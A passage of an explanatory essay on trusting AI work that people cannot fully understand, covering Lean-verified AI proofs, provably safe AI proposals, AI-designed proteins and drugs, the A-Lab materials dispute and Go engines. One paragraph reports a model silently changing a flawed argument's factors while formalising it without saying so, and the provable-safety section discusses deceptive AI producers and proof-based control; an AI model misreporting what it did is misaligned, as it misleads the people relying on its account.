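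The main obstacle has been the amount of labour required. At seL4's rate, verifying 900,000 lines would take one person about 2,000 years. AI systems may change this by writing the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proving. The programs were small, and the models are now old. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find a much harder proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

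If proofs become this easy to produce, the company's engineers will spend their time on the specification instead. That is a much better use of their time, since a specification can be a small fraction of the program's length.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, mathematicians had to decide how far to rely on a large set of AI-written proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

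According to OpenAI's repository, as quoted by Eigner and colleagues, about 42 per cent of "top-line results" have Lean proofs. This is a share of results, so the share of the 722 manuscripts with Lean proofs could be higher or lower. OpenAI wrote that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" and promised quick fixes. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI will add more Lean proofs as they become available.

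Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint. Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

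Only three of the 722 have been withdrawn, but outside checking has gone slowly, so the true error rate may be higher. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 families for reusable ideas and left their validity for further study. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

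His worry seems justified. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, though, so a flawed proof from OpenAI doesn't usually seem to mean a false theorem. That is some comfort to a mathematician who only wants to use a theorem, but she can't tell beforehand which conclusions will survive. If a result had a Lean proof, she would only need to read the formal statement carefully and run the kernel.

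### A correct proof of a different claim

Reading the formal statement carefully is most of the work. Eigner and colleagues divide any check into the claim the author states in words, the artefact the computer actually checks, and the verdict the computer returns. Lean's kernel ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but nothing in Lean checks that the artefact matches the claim, and AI systems increasingly write the artefact as well.

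In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrote a bad proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn this argument into a Lean proof. The model used the right factors without mentioning the change, and produced a correct proof, which Lean's kernel accepted. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

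OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has a similar mismatch. One estimate is stated with four extra derivatives in the printed paper but five in the Lean version, which makes the Lean result weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean proof is no evidence that the printed proof is right, though they don't claim that the printed proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

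A mismatch between a proof and its explanation matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to learn from the argument, and much less to an operator. If the kernel has accepted a proof meant to show that no cable will ever overload, the grid company cares whether the theorem is really about overloaded cables, but not whether the accompanying explanation describes the same proof.

Theorem statements can also be wrong. Eigner and colleagues mention a 2026 project that used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean, relied mostly on other AI systems to check the meaning, and produced many incorrect statements. Some errors are easy to miss. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a rule that limits the average load per working cable holds automatically when no cable is working.

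A dispute about physics shows why the choice of statement matters. In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. After physicists working with OpenAI's proof released the Lean code, a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argued that the theorem establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. If the post is right, OpenAI overstated the result even though the kernel checked the proof correctly.

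Eigner and colleagues propose a routine for catching such mismatches. The person responsible settles the claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can swap in an easier one later. The AI system then translates each formal statement back into plain words, and changes one assumption at a time to see whether the proof still works. If the proof works without an assumption that should matter, something is wrong with the statement. When a claim is ambiguous, the tools check both readings.

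Eigner and colleagues tried part of this on the claim that the largest value of *xe*^(−*x*), for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and a person had to decide which the author had meant. This is a sensible use of a person's limited time. But they admit that they haven't measured how often the routine finds mismatches, how much time it saves or adds, or what a careful reader would find without it. The same AI system wrote the statements for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time.

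### Demanding proofs of safety

Some researchers want to extend this to AI outputs in general. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI systems and their outputs only with a proof that they meet human-written safety requirements. They would build this rule into hardware, so that a chip wouldn't run code without a valid proof. Their central argument is that finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but checking one doesn't. A producer that wants to deceive its operator can write a persuasive explanation, but a kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. If this works, it addresses Yudkowsky's worry about deception better than any amount of reading or testing could.

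Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a proof would need:

| Part | What it is | For the grid program |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the output affects the world | How power flows through the cables, and how demand and weather can change |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | No cable carries more than its limit |
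| Verifier | A program that provides a checkable proof that the output meets the specification in that model | A proof assistant such as Lean |

The proof could show that the chance of harm in the model stays below some limit, and need not show that harm is impossible.

The usual objection is to the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusion holds in the physical world only as far as the model matches that world. Engineers have good equations for power in a cable, but nobody has equations that predict what a new molecule will do in a human body, or how competitors and voters will react to a plan. Even the model behind CompCert's proof left out a limit on the size of a number, though it only had to describe a single chip that people had designed and documented.

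Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow for a range of possibilities, as long as the range includes what actually happens, and people can watch for signs that it doesn't. For example, the grid company could assume, without modelling why people use electricity, that demand stays between 20 and 60 gigawatts and never changes by more than 3 gigawatts in an hour. It could then ask for a proof that no cable overloads under those conditions. If a heatwave pushes demand to 63 gigawatts, the proof no longer applies, but the company will see this on its meters and can switch to a backup schedule. An operator who relies on tests also assumes something about future demand, usually without writing it down.

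This is a good reply for the grid, but it depends on finding a range wide enough to cover what actually happens and narrow enough to prove something useful. There may be no such range for the retailer's pricing plan. The plan can't be proved profitable if the model lets competitors set any price, and if the model allows only small price changes, a competitor can make a larger one the next day. The retailer could still get a useful proof that the new software never charges a customer more than the shelf price, but this wouldn't show whether the plan is profitable.

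Proving that a new drug is safe is harder still, because we lack a specification as well as a model. Someone would have to translate "harmless to patients" into a statement about molecules and cells, and biologists don't know how to do that. A chemist could get a proof that a computer correctly calculated a molecule's shape from the equations she gave it, but she would still have to make the molecule to find out what it does.

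## Checking AI-designed molecules and proteins in the laboratory

Proteins show why the chemist would have to make her molecule. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so people write it as a string of letters. The chain folds up, and what it does depends mostly on its shape and on which atoms end up on the surface. To predict these, you would have to know how thousands of atoms pull on each other and on the water around them, which nobody can work out by reading the letters. Even a small change can matter a lot, as in sickle-cell disease, which comes from one changed amino acid in a chain of 146.

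Biologists often guess what a protein does by finding a similar one that somebody has already studied, but many AI designs have no close relatives. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, compared 1,315 proteins designed by Anthropic's AI system with every protein in the main public database of structures. For 98 per cent of them, the search found no match that shared even 30 per cent of the amino acid sequence. Computer programs can often predict a new protein's shape well, but people have to make the protein and test it to learn whether it works in a test tube or harms somebody's liver.

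In Shanehsazzadeh's project, people hardly reviewed the designs. They chose 16 target proteins for the designs to bind to, and two Claude models delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each run. Two outside laboratories then made every design exactly as delivered. One target clumped and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound to their target.

So human reviewers rejected none of the designs, and laboratory tests separated the good ones from the bad. This is sensible when a bad design never leaves the laboratory and the only loss is the expense of making it. Injecting the protein into a patient as the next step would be reckless, which is why drug developers put so many steps in between.

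### From a design to a medicine

Biologists call a test that measures one property, such as whether a protein binds to its target, an assay. A new medicine usually goes through several assays and then through trials in people:

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | There is a sequence or molecule to try | Whether it does anything |
| Computer scoring | Prediction programs expect it to fold and fit the target | Whether they are right about this target |
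| Expression (by cells) or synthesis (by chemists) | Somebody can make it | Whether it does its job |
| Binding or activity assay | It sticks to the target, or changes what the target does | Whether it also acts on other things |
| Structure | It has the predicted shape and holds the target in the intended place | Whether that has a useful effect |
| Cells | It has the wanted effect on living cells | How a whole body absorbs it, breaks it down and reacts to it |
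| Animals | Which organs it damages, and at roughly what dose | Whether people react the same way |
| Phase 1 trial | What dose a few dozen people, usually healthy, can tolerate for a short time | Whether it helps patients |
| Phase 2 trial | Whether it seems to help, and at what dose | Whether the benefit holds up in more patients |
| Phase 3 trial | Whether it beats a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of patients | Harms that are rare, slow, or limited to people the trial left out |
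| Monitoring after approval | What happens in ordinary use | Harms that nobody reports or connects with the drug |

The later steps take most of the time and money. One of Claude's runs on a single target took a day and had a computing budget of $10,000. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. Designing a molecule in a day instead of a year therefore saves a year out of perhaps fifteen.

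A protein that binds its target may also bind something else. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes a test that checked designs against all 127 targets in a set instead of only the intended ones, and found off-target hits for every target. A laboratory can check a new design against a few hundred proteins, but the human body contains many thousands, and some appear only in certain tissues or during pregnancy.

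The immune system may attack an unfamiliar protein, which can stop the drug working or make the patient very ill. Animal tests predict immune reactions poorly. In 2006, six healthy men in London took an antibody called TGN1412 at about one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. Within hours, all six were critically ill. They survived, and researchers now usually give the first dose of such a drug to one person at a time.

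Animal tests can also miss the drug's intended effect. Of the 233 binders that Shanehsazzadeh's laboratories tested on the mouse version of their target, 130 bound it. These included 68 of the 69 binders for TREM2, a protein on immune cells, but only 2 of the 36 for PD-L1, which some tumours use to avoid attack by the immune system. If a drug doesn't bind the mouse protein, a mouse study might still reveal that it poisons the kidneys, but not the effects of binding its target.

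### What counts as a hit

Drug designers report a *hit rate*, the share of tested designs that worked. A company choosing between producers will want to compare these rates, but the rates depend heavily on what people count.

For binding, the main choice is how tightly a design must bind to count as a hit. A loose binder may be useless as a drug but still a good starting point for a chemist. Chemists measure tightness by the concentration of the target at which half of the designed protein is bound to it, so a lower number means tighter binding. Claude's 354 binders range from a few thousand nanomolar to less than 0.1. The hit rate is 27 per cent if we count them all, 15 per cent if we count only those below 100 nanomolar, and 3 per cent if we count only those below 1 nanomolar.

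Hit rates also depend on which designs are counted. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 of 35 designs bound PD-L1, and all 35 were tested successfully. For another target, IFNAR2, it reports four hits out of nine, or 44 per cent, but that counts only designs the laboratory could produce. If the laboratory had failed to produce nine others, the rate per design ordered would be 22 per cent. Shanehsazzadeh counts designs that didn't express as failures, which is fairer to a buyer who has to pay for them. But that report also leaves out the 120 designs for the target that clumped. With them included, the rate would be 25 per cent.

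Hit rates also don't show how many designs the producer discarded before testing. *TorchCraft* (2026) found binders for all four of its targets after picking candidates from 3,000 designs per target. Discarding so many is fine for an operator who pays only for laboratory work, since computers do it cheaply.

Antibodies are harder to design than small proteins. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports a 16 per cent hit rate for the company's Chai-2 model, with at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets. The company says this is over 100 times better than earlier computational methods. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen*, several academic and industrial laboratories independently tested designs from another model, BoltzGen. Outside testing makes it harder for developers to choose flattering tests.

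The target often matters more than the designer. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories in Shanehsazzadeh's project, has also run open competitions where anyone could submit designs. Six of the competition targets were also among Claude's:

| Target | Competition entries that bound | Claude's designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 36 of 94 (38%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 6 of 100 (6%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
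| RBX1 | 9 of 245 (4%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 69 of 666 (10%) | 19 of 90 (21%) |
| EGFR | 20 of 284 (7%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 106 (1%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

Anthropic made this comparison, and it wasn't controlled. Claude could read the results of four of these competitions, and its designs could count as binders on evidence from either laboratory, while the competition entries had only Adaptyv's. Using only Adaptyv's measurements removes seven binders from the TREM2 count and five from the RBX1 count, which doesn't change the overall result. The 27 per cent average is a poor forecast for a new target, because Claude's rate ranged from 80 per cent on TREM2 to none of 90 designs on a bacterial protein called MBP.

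Computer scores didn't predict which targets would go badly. The designs for Claude's three worst targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while those for two much more successful targets scored 0.72. The scores were more useful for choosing among designs for the same target. Across 41 ranked lists, 49 per cent of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28 per cent of all the designs. An operator can therefore use the scores to decide which designs to make first, but she still needs to test designs in the laboratory.

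Shanehsazzadeh says that the evidence is "binding, not structure or function". Nobody confirmed that the designs have the predicted shapes or tested whether they change what their targets do.

An AI-written genome faces a much broader test, because all its genes have to work together. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, the models generated roughly 300 candidates, and 16 of them produced viable viruses. One of the 16 packs its DNA with a protein from a distant relative of the virus used as a template, and electron microscope images confirmed that the protein was in place. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and the team kept viruses that cause disease out of the training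 data. But viability shows only that a phage can infect certain bacteria in a laboratory, and because phages copy themselves, one would be hard to remove if it got out.

### When the assay is wrong

Assays also make mistakes, and these matter most when few designs work. Suppose an assay detects 90 per cent of the designs that work and wrongly gives a positive for 2 per cent of those that don't. A company tests 10,000 designs:

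- If 5 per cent work, the assay finds 450 of the 500 good ones and gives 190 false positives. About 70 per cent of the positives are real.
- If 0.5 per cent work, it finds 45 of the 50 good ones and gives 199 false positives. Only 18 per cent of the positives are real.

The assay is equally accurate in both cases. A positive multiplies the odds that a design works by 0.9 / 0.02, or 45, but this only raises odds of 1 to 199 to 45 to 199, which are still poor. The company would also report a hit rate of 2.4 per cent, almost five times the true rate. A positive result is more trustworthy when the producer is better, because more of its designs work.

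The company can run a second assay on the 244 positives. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, about 40 of the 45 good designs and about 4 of the 199 bad ones will pass again, so 91 per cent of the remaining designs will be good. However, the two assays together miss 19 per cent of the good designs, up from 10 per cent with the first alone.

Repeating the same assay is much less useful. A sticky protein that clings to the sensor instead of the target will do so again the next day. If half of the false positives have a cause like this, a repeat leaves about 100 of them, and only 29 per cent of the designs that pass twice are good. The second assay should work differently, so that whatever caused a false positive in the first is unlikely to cause one in the second.

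Shanehsazzadeh's two laboratories produced the proteins in different ways and measured binding in different formats. They agreed on 89 per cent of the designs that both measured, compared with about 62 per cent expected by chance. For one design, a laboratory's data seemed to show weak binding to the Nipah protein and passed its quality check, but the other laboratory detected no binding. The first laboratory had also tested the design against an unrelated protein and got the same signal, which probably came from a change in the liquid flowing over the sensor. Another design failed to express at one laboratory but bound well at the other, so a second assay can also identify a good design that the first missed.

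Shanehsazzadeh wrote the rule for combining the two sets of results after both had come in, and so could have chosen one that made the results look better. But the rule had little effect, removing one of the 336 binders in Adaptyv's count and adding 19. The data are public, so anyone can try another rule.

### A robot laboratory that misread its results

Correct laboratory measurements can still lead to a wrong conclusion, especially if the only check is whether they fit the intended product. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-Lab, which tries to make solid materials that computers have predicted. Robots mix and heat powders, then scan the product with X-rays. The atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and a program compares this pattern with the one expected from the target material.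 If they don't match, A-Lab changes the recipe and tries again. Chemistry World reports that A-Lab ran for 17 days and was claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked the results by hand and found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In 18 cases, the expected pattern fitted the measured one very badly. Three compounds were already in the standard database.

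The most common problem, in 24 cases, was that the robots may have made a known material instead of the predicted one. In many of the predicted materials, two kinds of metal atom alternate in a fixed pattern, like the colours on a chessboard. Chemists already knew versions in which the same atoms are arranged at random. If the two metals scatter X-rays about equally, as tin and antimony do, both versions give almost the same peaks, so the scan can't show which one the robots made. Leeman and colleagues thought the known version was more likely in each case.

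Leeman and colleagues trace this to looking only for confirmation. A-Lab checked whether the X-ray pattern fitted the new material, but it also needed to check whether known materials could explain the pattern just as well. When X-rays can't distinguish between the two, chemists have to use another kind of measurement.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work on A-Lab, soon conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the samples, as quoted in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later replied formally in *Author Correction*. They say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the corrected title replaces "novel materials" with "inorganic materials". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the other 40 by hand, and reviewers checked the reanalysis.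 They say the platform was right about 36, and the results for the other four were inconclusive.

The critics won the argument about novelty, but the two sides still seem to disagree about what the robots made. The disagreement may partly be about definitions, since a material with the right elements in the right proportions can count as a success even if its atoms aren't in the predicted order. Whether the order matters to an operator depends on what she wanted the material for. If a computer predicted that the ordered version would make a good battery, a disordered version may not make one.

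### AI-designed drugs in people

Few AI-designed drugs have reached human trials. Bilodeau reports that those tested so far tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but that this advantage may not last into later phases. That wouldn't be surprising, because phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, and chemists have plenty of data for teaching an AI system which molecules people tolerate. Later phases test whether acting on the drug's target helps with the disease, which is often unknown beforehand. For example, a drug for the nerve disease ALS from the company Verge Genomics never got past an early trial.

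Rentosertib is the best test so far of a drug for which AI supplied both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a possible cause of the scarring, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for formal safety studies in about 18 months. The molecule reduced scarring in animals, and 78 healthy people then took part in a phase 1 trial.

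*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's phase 2a trial (a small, early phase 2 trial), which randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. After 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF* (2025). The approved drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it, so a real improvement would be important.

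It is too early to count on a benefit. Each group had about 18 patients, and 60 mg was the best of three doses, so some of its advantage may be luck. But patients seemed to do better as the dose rose, which is less likely to happen by luck alone. The trial's main purpose was to check safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all the groups and inconclusive data on quality of life. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists some liver toxicity among the adverse events. About 53 patients took the drug, so by the 3/*n* rule, a side effect that none of them had could still affect as many as one patient in 18. The trial was also too short to reveal a harm that takes a year to appear.

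The next trial should answer some of this. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a placebo-controlled trial that will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). If half the patients get the drug, the trial could still miss a side effect that affects one in 60.

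Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further along. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. AI did less for zasocitinib than for rentosertib, because researchers already knew that blocking its target, a protein called TYK2, helps with psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, Takeda (2026) found that about 70 per cent of patients on the pill had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on placebo and 31 per cent on an older drug, apremilast. Takeda has tested it in nearly 3,000 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027.

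Takeda calls the pill generally well tolerated, but 3.0 per cent of patients who took it had a serious adverse event by week 16, compared with less than 1 per cent on placebo and 1.5 per cent on apremilast. Some of these events may be unrelated to the drug, and regulators will review each one as they would for any other drug. Their decision rests on what happened to the patients, so by this stage it hardly matters that nobody could have judged the molecule by looking at it.

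### Do experiments make understanding unnecessary?

Zasocitinib seems to support the view that thorough enough experiments can replace understanding, as Alex John London argued for medicines in general. This view is stronger for molecules than for code or plans, because an experiment tests the actual molecule, while a proof would require someone to write a model of it first, and because one dose is chemically almost identical to the next.

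One objection to relying on experiments is that they reveal only what somebody thought to measure. An assay for binding to PD-L1 won't show whether the protein damages the liver, and A-Lab didn't test for known materials because nobody had set it up to do so.

This objection is partly right, but some measurements can detect harms that nobody has thought of. A trial that counts every death includes deaths from causes no one predicted, which is how doctors learned that the two heart-rhythm drugs were killing patients. However, such broad measures require many patients. Suppose 1 per cent of patients would die during a trial anyway, and the drug doubles this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group. Most early trials have far fewer, and the patients would bear the risk.

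Checking a molecule for a danger can be much easier once researchers understand what causes it. Terfenadine, a popular allergy drug, occasionally caused a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat, mostly in people whose bodies couldn't break it down properly. Researchers found that it blocked a channel in heart cells. Drug companies now test new molecules on that channel before any person takes them, so an inexpensive assay can catch a danger that was once discovered only after patients died.

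An operator can test an AI-designed molecule without understanding how it works, but she needs people who understand the body well enough to choose the tests. If the AI that designed the molecule also suggests the tests, she should ask someone else which tests are missing.

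## Playing moves that a superhuman game engine recommends

Go players have spent about ten years acting on advice they can't explain, and they find out within hours whether they won. In Go, two people take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals, by four games to one. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that commentators almost unanimously said no human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game.

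An engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. Professionals use engines before a game but may not use them during it, so they follow the engine's advice for part of the job and do the rest themselves.

### Studying the blue spot

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, starts every morning with the engine KataGo. It marks its top-rated move with a blue spot and shows the chance of winning for each option, but doesn't show why the move is good. Shin tries to work that out, which takes up most of his waking hours before a match. Michelle Kim described his routine in MIT Technology Review in February 2026, in a report that shares much of its text with Griffin's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026). A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk (Go) League found that Shin's moves matched an AI system's 37.5 per cent of the time, compared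 with an average of 28.5 per cent for all players.

Even he doesn't understand all of the engine's moves. Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, told the magazine that the intuition she had built up over the years turned out to be wrong. She now learns from KataGo more by developing a gut feeling than by reasoning about each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says that top players can copy the moves but haven't yet worked out the general principles behind them.

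Chess players prepare in a similar way. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following sequences they have checked with an engine.

People can probably learn to understand some of these moves. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, and used puzzles to teach them to grandmasters. Testing the grandmasters on positions they have never seen is a good way to check whether they learned the concepts or only memorised the answers. Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who has looked for Go concepts inside a similar program, told the magazine that what players have learned so far is "probably only a small portion" of what they could learn.

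### Did the players get better?

In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. (The first author, Minkyu Shin, is a marketing researcher, not the player.) For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 54 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 51 per cent, the human's move scores 97.

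The scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and strong engines became available. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before strong engines were available, these new moves scored about 0.6 points worse than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.6 points and new moves by 1.1, so new moves were on average only about 0.1 points worse than familiar ones.

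In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, disagrees with the paper. He thinks its data suggest that engines have had a minimal effect on how well people play. The improvement seems large to me, if the scores are right, even though it is only 0.6 points per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so it would add up to about 18 points of winning chance against an opponent who hadn't improved.

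The scores used to measure players' progress may not be quite right, because they come from KataGo. Professional Go players who study KataGo will play more like it, and their scores will rise even in positions where it is wrong. KataGo is so much stronger than any human that playing more like it is usually an improvement, but it would be better to measure progress without relying on its evaluations.

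The study also can't prove that engines caused the change, because it had no comparison group of professionals without them. The timing is still good evidence, since it would be odd for play to stay flat for 66 years and then improve just then for some other reason. It is less clear whether new moves caused any of the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open.

The roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, which should not have happened if players had simply memorised the engine's moves. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players' replies also improved when an opponent departed from the engine's choice.

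These results make it unlikely that players were only reciting whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against other kinds of memorising. A player who doesn't choose the engine's top-ranked move may be playing its second-ranked move, which she has also studied. A position can also be new as a whole and still contain a corner pattern that both players know by heart. In a July 2026 game between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, one such pattern settled about a quarter of the board and took the game to move 53 in about five minutes, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

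Players may also have learned to find good moves without being able to say why the moves are good, as Kim Chae-young describes. If this skill works in positions nobody has tried, it is a kind of understanding. But it is hard to teach, and a player who relies on it can't easily tell when it has stopped working.

### Who plays the next move?

The most common way to misuse an engine's advice is to forget who will be playing the rest of the game. The chance of winning that an engine shows for a move *m* can differ greatly from the chance that a particular player has after making it:

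- *V*ₑ(*m*), the value under the engine's play, is the chance of winning if the engine makes all the later moves, for both sides.
- *V*ₚ(*m*), the value under the player's play, is the chance of winning if she makes her own later moves, against the opponent she actually has.

An engine recommends the move with the highest *V*ₑ, but the player needs the one with the highest *V*ₚ. Suppose the recommended move leads to a line in which only one move holds the position on each of her next ten turns. If she finds each with probability 0.8, she finds all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

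Suppose the engine gives this move a 70 per cent chance of winning, but her chance falls to 20 per cent if she misses any of the ten. Then *V*ₚ is 0.11 × 70 + 0.89 × 20, or about 25 per cent. She would do about twice as well with a quieter move that the engine rates at 55 per cent and that she can follow up well enough to win half the time. The recommended move is better only if she has a more than 95 per cent chance of finding each of the ten.

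The 11 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the player's chances of finding each move are independent. But whether she finds all ten may depend on whether she understands the plan behind the line. If she has an 80 per cent chance of understanding it, and always finds the moves when she does, she will play the whole line correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Understanding the plan therefore helps her much more when she has to continue alone than when she can consult the engine at every move, because with the engine her chance of winning is already close to *V*ₑ.

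An official of the Korea Baduk Association told Segye Ilbo (*프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*) that Go players often leave the engine's sequence partway through because they can't fully follow it, and that fights in the centre of the board often start at that point.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, calculates how hard it is to follow an engine's line in chess. Engines measure advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Barthelemy takes the gap Δ between the best move and the second best, and gives each player a number Δ₀ for how small a gap she can notice. Her chance of choosing the best move is then

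1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

The chance of finding a whole line is the product of these chances over all its half-moves. (A half-move is one player's turn, so she has to foresee her opponent's best replies as well.) Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. For a line of eight half-moves that all have the same gap, the formula gives:

| Gap between best and second-best move | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
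|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centipawns | 0.6% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 50 centipawns | 2% | 8% | 95% |
| 200 centipawns | 36% | 86% | Almost 100% |

Barthelemy then applied this to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. He counted a line as hard if the player's chance of finding all of it was below one in 16. The lines were often hard for beginners and intermediate players, even when one side was well ahead, but were hard for experts mostly when neither side led by much. About 64 per cent of the positions were within one pawn of equal.

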